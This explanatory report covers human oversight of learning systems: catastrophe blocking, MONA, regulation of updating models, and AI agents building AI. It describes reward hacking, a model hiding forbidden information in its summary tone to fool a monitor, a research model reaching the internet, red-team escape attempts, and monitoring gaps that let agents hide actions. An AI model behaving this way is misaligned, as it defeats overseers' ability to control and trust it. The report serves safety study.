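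### Blocking catastrophic actions

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues described an early experiment on this in *Trial without Error* (2017). A person watched an agent learn to play Atari games and stepped in on single actions rather than updates. For about four and a half hours, the game ran slowly enough for the person to check every frame and block any action that would cause a "catastrophe", such as shooting the player's own defences in Space Invaders. A neural network then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over the blocking, while the agent continued learning at full speed.

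Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each of three games. With blocking, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The researchers had chosen dangers that a player can avoid at the last moment, which made blocking easier.

In the third game, Road Runner, losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, but the agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating that level. After 16 million frames, it found a way to die in the top right corner of the screen, which the blocking network didn't classify as dangerous. The agent had exploited a weakness in the network, as agents can with other evaluators.

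This failure was fairly legible. Videos showed what the agent was doing, and the researchers searched the network's 20,000 training frames for labelling mistakes. After they spent 20 minutes correcting the labels and retrained the network, deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

The method also takes a lot of human time. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

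$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time needed to judge one frame, $\rho$ is the number of frames per attempted catastrophe and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the network needs to see. In Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the danger, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000, and collecting the same examples from such an agent would have taken 110 days. Agents and networks have improved greatly since 2017, so the particular numbers are history. But it is still true that a safer learner gives its overseer fewer dangerous examples to learn from.

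### When human input makes learning faster

Having a person in the loop doesn't always slow learning. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained robot arms on tasks such as inserting a memory card into a circuit board and assembling a car dashboard. The robot started from 20 to 30 human demonstrations and then practised, earning a reward only when it completed the task. A person watched and took over when the robot got stuck or was heading for a state it couldn't recover from.

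On most tasks, the robot succeeded in all 100 test runs after one to two and a half hours of training. To measure the effect of the corrections, the researchers trained it on three tasks without them and increased the number of demonstrations to 200.

| Task | With human corrections | Without corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 100% | 48% |
| Assembling a dashboard | 100% | 0% |
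| Flipping an object in a pan | 100% | 100% |

The corrections were decisive on the two assembly tasks, where a small early error can ruin everything that follows, but had no effect on the fast flipping motion, which is hard for a person to correct in progress.

Practice mattered as much as human help. A robot that only imitated people, with a comparable amount of human input, succeeded in 49.7% of runs on average and took 9.6 seconds per task, compared with 5.4 for the robot that also practiced. The practicing robot needed fewer corrections as it improved, and eventually none. But Luo and colleagues warn against long interventions that lead the robot to success, because it then overestimates how well it was doing before the person took over.

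The person in this experiment supplied new information and didn't hold updates back, so the result doesn't support using an approval queue. But it suggests that an hour of human time can help more during learning than at the end. *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* (Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from over 10,000 test runs on real robots. Letting robots practise alone and train on their own successes improved performance by about 10%, but a few more human demonstrations often improved it more and took less effort.

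They also found that leaving a robot alone takes preparation. A robot learning to hang an oven mitt on a hook got the mitt stuck or dropped it out of reach about once in 100 runs. Each such accident stops the learning until someone steps in. The researchers tied a string to the mitt so that the robot could pull it back. This made the failure reversible, and the robot could practise without a person standing by.

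Recent work is giving people a smaller role. *ReF-HIL* (2026) still relies on a person to correct the robot in five real assembly and handling tasks. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second learning agent decides when to intervene, what correction to make and when to hand control back, with human takeover as a backstop. This saves human time, but the second agent has to detect danger as reliably as the person did.

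### Rewarding only what an overseer understands

Another way to make failures legible is to keep the system from learning plans that its overseer can't follow. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a step partly for what happens later, so an agent can learn an odd first step only because it leads to a high score at the end, and the overseer may never understand why it worked.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove this incentive. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Each step earns its immediate reward plus a score for how useful the overseer expects it to be, and nothing from later steps. An ordinary agent learns to maximise

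$$r(s_i,a_i)+\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j),$$

where $s_i$ is the situation at step $i$, $a_i$ is the action and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. A MONA agent learns to maximise only

$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i)+r^{A}(s_i,a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The overseer judges the step before seeing any results. An agent can still learn long plans this way, as long as each step looks sensible to the overseer at the time.

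In one experiment, a language model read a loan application, rewrote it without the applicant's nationality, and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

The model with ordinary training learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and then used that tone to make its decision. It scored higher than an honest model could, and the monitor almost never flagged a problem. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its decisions. The later decision did not affect the reward for its summaries,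 so training did not encourage it to put a signal in them.

In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training produced tests that were correct but so simple that a bad program could pass them. The model trained with MONA earned a lower reward during training but wrote better programs, as measured by separate tests.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as flattering a user in one reply. It also fails if the approval depends on results. When the researchers based approval on how well a fixed copy of the model did with the summary, the hidden signals came back. MONA agents also can't learn strategies that are excellent but baffling, such as AlphaGo's move 37, which surprised expert Go players in 2016.

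Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of January 2025, whose failures they considered limited and detectable. OpenAI has since found that one training run rewarded some attempts to probe forbidden infrastructure, which casts some doubt on that judgement, though nobody has shown that MONA would have prevented those rewards. The overseers in the MONA experiments were software, so the results don't show how well people would do the job.

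Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied MONA with an imperfect overseer. The agent moves on a small grid, where it can cheat by blocking a camera and collecting its reward twice. In the data released with the original work, the agent with ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of runs, and the MONA agent with perfect approval never did. When Heath replaced perfect approval with a trained classifier, the best agent never cheated either, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of runs. It had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may have learned too little to do either.

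### Delay does harm too

The decision rule assumes that delaying an update forgoes a benefit of only $1,000 a day. Some updates are worth far more because they end ongoing harm. If the current version does $10,000 of damage a day and an update would stop it, the gate's cost rises from $7,625 to $71,750. Review would then be worth its cost only if the expected irreversible loss were above about $2 million.

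Arrow, Fisher and Henry's argument supports delay when starting late does little harm and a wrong start can't be undone. But delaying an update can also cause people permanent harm, and the same reasoning then counts against waiting.

An organisation can often avoid the dilemma by rolling back to an earlier version at once and sending the new repair through human review. If every earlier version is also wrong, as at the simulated bank, it would be better to release the repair quickly to a small share of cases while a person watches.

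### Small failures as lessons

A fast loop also makes more mistakes to learn from. If it releases 100 updates in a quarter and 5% are harmful, its staff see five failures. At the same rate of harm, a loop that releases ten updates a quarter averages one failure every two quarters, so its staff may have little practice when something serious happens. Luo and colleagues' results support the general idea, since their robots surpassed human demonstrations by making mistakes and recovering from them.

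But agents don't always learn to avoid a failure by experiencing it. Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that were free to cause catastrophes but received a large penalty for each one. These agents never stopped causing them entirely. In Pong, this was apparently because an agent forgot why the forbidden zone was bad while it played safely. Its chance of trying the catastrophic move drifted between one in a billion and 30%. When the researchers switched off further learning in an agent that had mastered the game, its attempts at that move fell from about 12 to 3 per 1,000 games. So a learner may need to keep repeating a catastrophe to remember to avoid it, unless something outside the learner blocks the action.

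Small failures are also informative about large ones only when the two share a cause. A loop might become very good at avoiding clumsy wording without learning anything about deleting files. And someone has to notice and explain a failure before anything can be learned from it, as Cursor's staff did with their coding agent's reward hacks.

The argument for failing fast is convincing when failures do little harm and are easy to see and reverse. When a single failure could end the business or kill someone, there may be no second attempt in which to apply the lesson.

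### Gates graded by consequence and reversibility

Most loops produce both harmless and dangerous updates, so putting them all through the same human review is wasteful. Suppose nine updates in ten carry no irreversible loss, and the tenth carries an expected loss of $1 million if it is harmful. With the other invented values unchanged, reviewing every update loses $242,500 per 100 updates compared with reviewing none, while reviewing only the dangerous tenth gains $290,750.

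The sorting doesn't have to be very accurate. A needless review loses $5,925, while a useful one gains $29,075, so an update is worth sending to a person if it has more than about a 17% chance of belonging to the dangerous group.

Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, describe a graded scheme for the actions of robots and self-driving cars. It has four levels. A person does the task, approves each action beforehand, watches and can intervene, or is absent. The system learns from approvals and overrides where it can manage with less help, but needs a person's permission before it tries a level that its current limits forbid. The researchers recommend tighter limits at the start wherever failure would be expensive. A similar scheme for updates at the bank might look like this:

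| Update | If it goes wrong | Can staff undo it? | Suitable gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the order in which analysts see alerts | Analysts lose some time | Yes, within minutes | Automatic test and a log |
| Flags more kinds of match | Customers face needless delays | Mostly | Automatic test, then a release to a few cases |
| Stops flagging a kind of match | Money reaches a sanctioned person | The software, but not the payments | Automatic test, then a person's approval |
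| Deletes stored cases or changes the test | The bank loses its means of spotting errors | Often not | Approval by a person outside the team, after a waiting period |

The loop must not sort its own updates. If updates labelled "minor" go live more easily, a loop that learns from its approval record will tend to produce updates with that label. A fixed rule that sorts updates by which files and settings they touch is cruder but harder to game.

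Moving a kind of update to a lighter gate should require evidence as well as permission. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such updates are harmful, staff need to check about 300 and find none that are harmful. A loop that edits help pages might reach that number in a few months. The simulated bank's gate admitted fewer than two updates per rule change, so the bank would never collect enough cases to justify removing the person.

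## What do medicine, banking and aviation require before a system may learn in use?

Regulators can approve each update, approve in advance a method for making updates, or accept only systems that stay fixed in use. The US medical device regulator uses the first two approaches. Aviation authorities have so far provided only for fixed systems, and US bank regulators leave most of the decision to the banks. The European Union's AI Act, which covers many industries, allows a system to keep learning within limits its developer described beforehand.

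| Field | Who approves a change | What may change without new approval | What is known of the effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | The regulator, one change at a time or through a plan | Minor features, and anything that follows the plan | How many plans exist, but not how patients fared |
| US banks | The bank's own staff | Whatever the bank's policy allows | Nothing yet for the 2026 guidance |
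| Aviation (EU and US) | The aviation authority, or the manufacturer if the change is minor | Minor design changes | A strong safety record, for software that doesn't learn |
| High-risk systems under the EU AI Act | The developer or an independent body | Changes described at the first assessment | Nothing yet, because the duties don't apply until 2027 |

### Medicine: approving a plan for future changes

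In the United States, a company that changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness generally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. If it retrained its software every month, it would submit 12 applications a year. The FDA aims to decide on the most common type of application within 90 days, so about three versions would be awaiting a decision at any time.

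Since 2022, US law has allowed an alternative called a predetermined change control plan (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*). The company describes its future changes when it applies to sell the device, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The company can then make those changes without applying again. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, dates from August 2025 (August 18, according to Yoo (2025), *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*). This guidance calls for the same three parts as the December 2024 edition, the source of the details below.

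The first part describes the changes. The FDA recommends a short list of specific changes that the company can test, and it wants to know how often updates will come and whether every device will get the same one. In one of its hypothetical examples, software sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The company plans to retrain the software to reduce false alarms while keeping its sensitivity within a set margin of the original device's. The company can release a retrained version that meets both conditions. If retraining also enables the software to predict instability before it begins, the company can't add that claim without a new application, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

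The second part is the method for making and testing each change. It covers data, retraining, performance tests and release, including how the company will monitor the new version. The test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from other hospitals. The company must compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version, which helps prevent the two kinds of gradual decline seen in Feng and colleagues' simulations.

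If a version fails its test, the company has to record the failure and leave the change out. It may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. This exception is reasonable when, say, a file was corrupted, but it also gives the company a reason to look for an outside cause whenever it dislikes a result.

The third part, the impact assessment, sets out the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. Changes that are harmless alone can do damage together, as in the faked-scan detector described earlier.

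### Automatic updates

A plan must state whether software will install the changes automatically or a person will take part. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates but regards them as more complex. It suggests that companies set firm limits on what an automatic update may change and discuss their approach with the agency before submitting an application.

The FDA therefore doesn't require a human gate for each update, but its quality rules separately require manufacturers to review and approve design changes. A company with automatic updates would presumably have to meet that requirement by approving the procedure and its limits, since nobody would look at each new version.

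Devices may also adapt separately at each hospital. That could suit local patients better, but it makes failures harder to detect. If 200 hospitals each have their own version, a fault may affect only one of them, and staff there can't learn much from the other hospitals.

A company must follow its authorised plan, even though the guidance isn't binding. Departing from the plan generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA can have it seized. In another of the agency's examples, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it for a group of patients named in the plan, but has to judge the results by a different standard from the one the plan described. The company would probably need a new application because it didn't follow the planned method, even though the plan listed the change.

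### Few devices have a plan

In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) looked for these plans among AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. According to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), they found plans for 43 of 794 devices, or 5.4%. The public documents for 72% of the plans covered all four elements the researchers looked for: the changes, the method, the impact assessment and how users would learn of an update. For the other 12 or so plans, a hospital could not learn everything the FDA recommends disclosing from those documents.

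Dabek and colleagues call the low number a possible missed opportunity to improve devices, and say that the barriers have not yet been identified. Some companies may not intend to retrain their software. Many of these devices also reached the market before the FDA finished its guidance in December 2024, so the share may rise.

The study counted plans and what companies disclosed about them. It did not measure how many updates companies have made under the plans, how many failed their tests, or whether patients did better. Without that data, nobody can tell whether approving a method in advance works as well as approving each change.

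The FDA has not decided how to regulate devices built on generative AI. Its usual approach is to test a device on a representative sample of inputs. In an August 2026 discussion paper, quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the agency concedes that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for that. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* notes that the paper also raises the difficulty of devices that keep learning in use. The discussion paper sets no policy, and the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* invites comments until October 19, 2026.

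More monitoring would move the agency from gate towards switch. A rare misdiagnosis could then go unnoticed for a long time.

### Banking: the bank decides

On April 17, 2026, three US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on how banks should manage the risks of statistical models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

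Under this guidance, no regulator approves a model or an update in advance. The bank validates its own models, usually before first use. For a model that predicts which borrowers will default, validators examine whether its design and data make sense, then compare its predictions with what borrowers did. After release, staff monitor whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change. If it doesn't, the bank may adjust or rebuild it. A bank with an urgent need can use a model before validation is complete, but should consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

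How often a bank should repeat the validation depends partly on how often and how much the model changes, but the regulators set no threshold. A bank whose model updated itself every night would have to decide whether to validate each version, the updating procedure, or both.

The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to find a model's weaknesses, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed. OpenAI's testers apparently lacked that standing when they doubted the GPT-4o update.

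The guidance is not enforceable. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices. The law firm Davis Polk describes this as a deliberate change, because examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it were law.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because, the regulators say, these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving". It leaves each bank to work out suitable controls for them through its general risk management. The guidance also excludes simple rule-based software. It would therefore not cover the simulated bank's alert screener, which follows a fixed rule as Akhtyamov built it, nor a language-model agent that did the same screening. It would cover a conventional statistical model that scored the same name matches.

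US sanctions law can still hold the bank liable for a prohibited payment, even if it didn't know the payment was prohibited. The bank therefore has a strong reason to test updates that reduce flags, even if the guidance doesn't cover them.

In April, the regulators promised to ask the public "in the near future" for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. They had apparently not done so by October 2026, when Akhtyamov still described the request as forthcoming. It is also too early to know how the new guidance has affected banks' models.

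### Aviation: fixed before it flies

Aviation authorities approve the design of each type of aircraft, including its software. In the EU and the US, a major change needs the authority's approval, while manufacturers can handle minor changes under an agreed procedure. Software that retrained itself in flight would change the design without either process.

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning that covers models trained and frozen before approval, but not models that learn in operation. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap makes a similar distinction between "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, and "learning" AI, which continues to change. Neither the EASA guidance nor the US roadmap bans learning in operation outright,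 but neither provides a way to get such a system approved. For safety-critical software, this currently has much the same effect as a ban.

The main reason is the level of safety that aviation demands. For large passenger aircraft, a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the $3/n$ rule from earlier, showing this through experience alone would require

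$$n \approx \frac{3}{10^{-9}} = 3 \text{ billion}$$

flight hours without such a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need 1,000 years. Authorities therefore rely heavily on evidence about how engineers designed, built and checked the software. A system that changes in flight invalidates part of that evidence with every update, and there is no hope of replacing it with flight experience before the next update.

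The 1967 accident of a NASA X-15 rocket plane illustrates the danger. The plane's control system adjusted its own sensitivity in flight. After an electrical disturbance and a spin, the plane went into a steep dive. The control system began to oscillate, which kept it from reducing its sensitivity as the air grew denser. The plane broke up, killing the pilot, Michael Adams. The system adapted by a set formula instead of learning from data, so it only loosely resembles modern machine learning. But it failed within seconds in conditions that its designers had not foreseen.

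Software that doesn't change in use is also risky, because a known fault can stay in service for years. In July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. Both carried TCAS, which tells pilots how to avoid a collision. It told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. TCAS did not reverse its advice to the second crew. Engineers improved the logic for such cases, and standards bodies published the new version in 2008. The EU did not require it on existing aircraft until December 2015.

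The failure was easy to understand, but the correction took 13 years to become compulsory. Approval was only part of the delay, because airlines also had to install the new version on thousands of aircraft. Even so, aviation has an excellent safety record but makes corrections much more slowly than most other industries would accept.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Before releasing such a system, a developer must show in a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements. Developers of credit-scoring systems do this assessment themselves, while many medical devices must be assessed by an independent body.

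Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. If a system continues to learn after release, a change does not count as substantial when the developer determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The description must cover changes to both the system and its performance. This is similar to the FDA's approach, except that no outside authority reviews the plan for a credit-scoring system before release.

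Article 15(4) requires developers of systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. A lender, for example, never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. If it retrains its model only on accepted applicants, an early mistake about one group can persist, because nobody in that group gets the chance to disprove it by repaying a loan. Clinical models face a similar problem when their predictions affect the diagnoses they later learn from.

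Article 14 requires that people can oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. The article doesn't require anyone to approve an update. In Baum and Laux's terms, it mainly requires a switch. A lender could satisfy the article with staff who can override any credit decision, and still let a learning loop change the model within the limits described under Article 43(4).

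These duties do not yet apply. According to the National Law Review, a 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Civil aviation is largely exempt, but the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI. The simulated bank's screener would probably not count as high-risk, because it checks names against sanctions lists and doesn't assess anyone's credit.

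### Fixed systems decay

Critics of strict approval point out that a model can get worse without changing. Davis and colleagues showed this in 2017 with models that predict acute kidney injury in hospital patients. They built the models on US veterans' records from 2003 and tested them on records from the next nine years. The models continued to distinguish higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones about as well, but they increasingly overestimated the risk. Logistic regression deteriorated more than random forests and neural networks.

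EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of dying after heart surgery, deteriorated in the same way. Researchers developed it on patients from 1995. When Nashef and colleagues applied it to more than 22,000 patients from 2010, it predicted that 7.57% would die, but only 3.9% did. A hospital where 6% of similar patients died would have looked better than expected, although its death rate was about one and a half times the average. Some of the gap may reflect differences between countries, because the later study covered many more of them.

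Decay can also be sudden. Wong and colleagues (2021) studied a widely used warning system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in 24 US hospitals at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Daily alerts rose by 43% although the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. Many of the new patients were seriously ill, so some of the extra alerts may have been justified. Staff at the University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off.

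All three examples come from prediction tools outside the group of 794 devices. They show that fixed models can decay badly, but they do not show how many authorised devices are doing so or whether continuous learning would have been the best remedy. Halving every patient's predicted odds of death would have removed most of EuroSCORE's error without changing how it ranked patients. A company could easily describe such a recalibration in a plan, test it once a year and have a person check the result.

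Regulators recognize that models decay. The FDA offers its plans partly so that companies can keep devices up to date, and it expects them to monitor performance after each change. It is cautious mainly because some changes are hard to judge in advance. It believes, for example, that most changes to what a device is for are too hard to assess beforehand.

### What a list of permitted changes can't cover

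Advance approval works only for foreseeable changes. Akhtyamov argues that a loop could meet the condition in Article 43(4) if it edits only the harness, chooses from a fixed list of edits and uses a fixed test, because its developer can document the list and the test before release. No regulator has reviewed that argument.

His simulation also suggests what happens when the list is too short. In one version, the loop could adjust the ownership threshold and the types of match but could not replace the ownership check. When the rule changed to the effective stake, the loop proposed 1,890 edits over 30 runs, and the gate rejected all of them. Letting the loop propose more edits made no difference, because no edit on the list could express the new rule. Under an approved plan with the same list, the bank would have needed a fresh approval to replace the check.

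A longer list would have helped, but the regulator would also have had more to assess. If a plan permits ten independent, optional changes, the device can end up in any of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ versions. This is probably one reason the FDA asks for a limited number of changes and an account of their combined effect. Nobody can list the possible versions of an agent that writes free text into its own instructions. A plan for such an agent could only restrict which files it may edit, specify the tests each edit must pass and limit how far performance may move.

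The right approach for a system therefore depends on how fast its surroundings change, as well as how much harm a failure does. Aviation can freeze its software partly because the physics of flight stays the same, and engineers can retrain a model on the ground when air traffic changes. A hospital's mix of patients can change within weeks, as it did in 2020, and a sanctions rule can change overnight. In medicine and banking, a plan for foreseeable changes makes sense, but it needs a fast route to human approval for unforeseen ones.

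## What happens when AI does much of the work of improving AI?

In medicine, banking and aviation, engineers usually write a change and someone then approves it. At OpenAI and Anthropic, AI agents now write much of the code for the next model and help run the experiments used to develop it. People still decide what to build, whether to train it and whether to release it, but they can read only a small part of the work they base those decisions on.

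### What models do and what people decide

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index measuring how much of its AI research and development its Claude models do. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no person in the loop). At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none of the measured work was at AL5.

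"Leads" therefore describes carrying out a task, not choosing it. If someone asks Claude why a training run keeps crashing and gets back a diagnosis and a tested fix, that would probably count as AL4, even though a person noticed the problem and decided it mattered.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company now has an automated "research intern", meaning a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in the research organisation. Over half of their successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still involved at least one human intervention. People set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

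In January, OpenAI's agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they also did much more troubleshooting and monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny share of the text they produced. The amount of text is a poor measure of influence, because a decision to drop a line of research takes only one sentence. Agents could make many such decisions without raising planning's share much.

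Both companies measured themselves. Anthropic used its own models to rate internal records such as Slack messages. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks had succeeded, and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Such evidence calls for some caution. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the size and framing of a survey on model use. The September index uses work records instead, which addresses part of that criticism. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', so they could check the ratings.

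Software also does most of the monitoring. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. A monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked one in 47,000, or about 21,000. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sends about 50 of them to people. People therefore see about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and how useful their review is depends on how well the software selects those transcripts.

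### Engineering and judgement

Agents do best when a test can score the result. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* describes a task in which Claude makes the training code for a small model run faster. The average speed-up rose from 3-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. gentic.news reports that in an earlier safety-research test, agents closed 97% of a performance gap and two people closed about 23%. Two people are too few to represent researchers in general, and a clear score suits agents because they can try many variations against it.

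Choosing what to do next is harder to score. Anthropic took research sessions in which a researcher later went wrong, and showed models each session up to that point. Claude Mythos Preview picked a better next step than the researcher in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for the earlier Opus 4.5. But these sessions all contain a human mistake, so the result doesn't measure how often the model would pick a worse step when the researcher was right. Suppose researchers go wrong in one session in ten. A model that does better in 64% of those sessions improves 6.4% of all sessions. If it picks a worse step in 8% of the other sessions, it worsens 7.2% of all sessions, so following it would worsen more sessions than it improved.

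Kirgis and colleagues tested judgement more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, newer models may do better, and authors may judge work on their own questions harshly. Still, this outcome is what one would expect if agents were improving faster at carrying out research than at judging it. Without a reliable score, a person has to evaluate the work, and faster engineering gives that person more to evaluate.

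### How a fault could pass to the next model

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that if AI systems fully build their own successors, how people secure, monitor and shape them will matter much more. One reason is that a model can affect its successor by writing or selecting training examples, scoring the successor's answers, writing the training code or designing the tests the successor has to pass.

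If a model overlooks a certain kind of security hole, it will give full marks to programs with that hole when it grades them, so the next model will learn to write such programs. If the first model also designs the security tests, they won't cover the hole. The next model will then take over the same jobs with the same blind spot.

If a check finds the fault with probability $d$ in each generation, the chance that it survives $n$ generations is

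$$(1-d)^n.$$

If an independent check has a 30% chance of finding the fault in each generation, the fault has about a 24% chance of surviving four generations. If the faulty model helps to design the check and this cuts the chance of detection, $d$, to 5%, the fault's chance of surviving rises to about 81%.

This full sequence is hypothetical, but researchers have observed parts of it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, although the lists contained nothing about animals. The effect largely disappeared when the two models started from different base models. Successive models from one company often share a base model, so checking the training data for visible faults may not stop one model from passing a flaw to the next.

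Faults have also reached several commercial models. The goblin habit reached GPT-5.5 before OpenAI corrected it. *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a second-hand account of a company disclosure, describes a grading fault that affected GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models. OpenAI accidentally included the models' written reasoning when calculating their rewards, which can make that reasoning less reliable as evidence. The fault affected only a small fraction of the training samples and did not affect GPT-5.5. These cases show that one error in a company's training process can reach several models before anyone corrects it, though neither shows an AI researcher introducing a fault that its own tests then missed.

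### The training pauses of 2026

People corrected these loops several times in 2026 by stopping them. Most of the pauses involved reinforcement learning (RL), a training method in which software makes many small updates to a model's weights without human approval. Staff can intervene only in the run as a whole.

OpenAI's long-running model was an early case, though the company stopped its use rather than its training. Staff paused access because they saw failures during limited internal use that existing tests had not covered. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), they built new tests from those failures, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole runs and gave users more control before restoring limited access.

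The pauses in the table affected training itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the summer measures. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* covers the September pause, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) covers Anthropic's delay.

| Company and date | Trigger | What stopped | How long | Conditions or work before restarting |
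|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | The Hugging Face intrusion and early evidence about Astra's hacking abilities | RL on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | More secure research environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, summer | The same | The largest planned RL run | Still on hold on August 18 | Smaller runs and more evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI, September | A research model used a configuration error to reach the internet | RL training and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, until October 1 | Attempted break-outs by test agents, repairs and tighter network limits |
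| Anthropic, November | No incident, but a stricter safety standard | Pre-training of the next model | At least six weeks, until January | Satisfactory progress on security |

Over the summer, Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). A month before that report, the company had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

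Pausing work on one model may do little to slow a company down. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, the model that worried it most, after finding that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the RL work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. But researchers soon found other uses for the computers, and the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%.

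The September pause ended after OpenAI sent teams of AI agents to try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the internet, and staff repaired the weaknesses. Agents suit this job because they are likely to try what a similar agent would try during training, but a more capable successor could find a route they missed. OpenAI reported no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so a route that is harder to exploit may still exist.

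Outsiders have only partly checked the repairs. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in 2026, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that neither organisation has verified the fixes.

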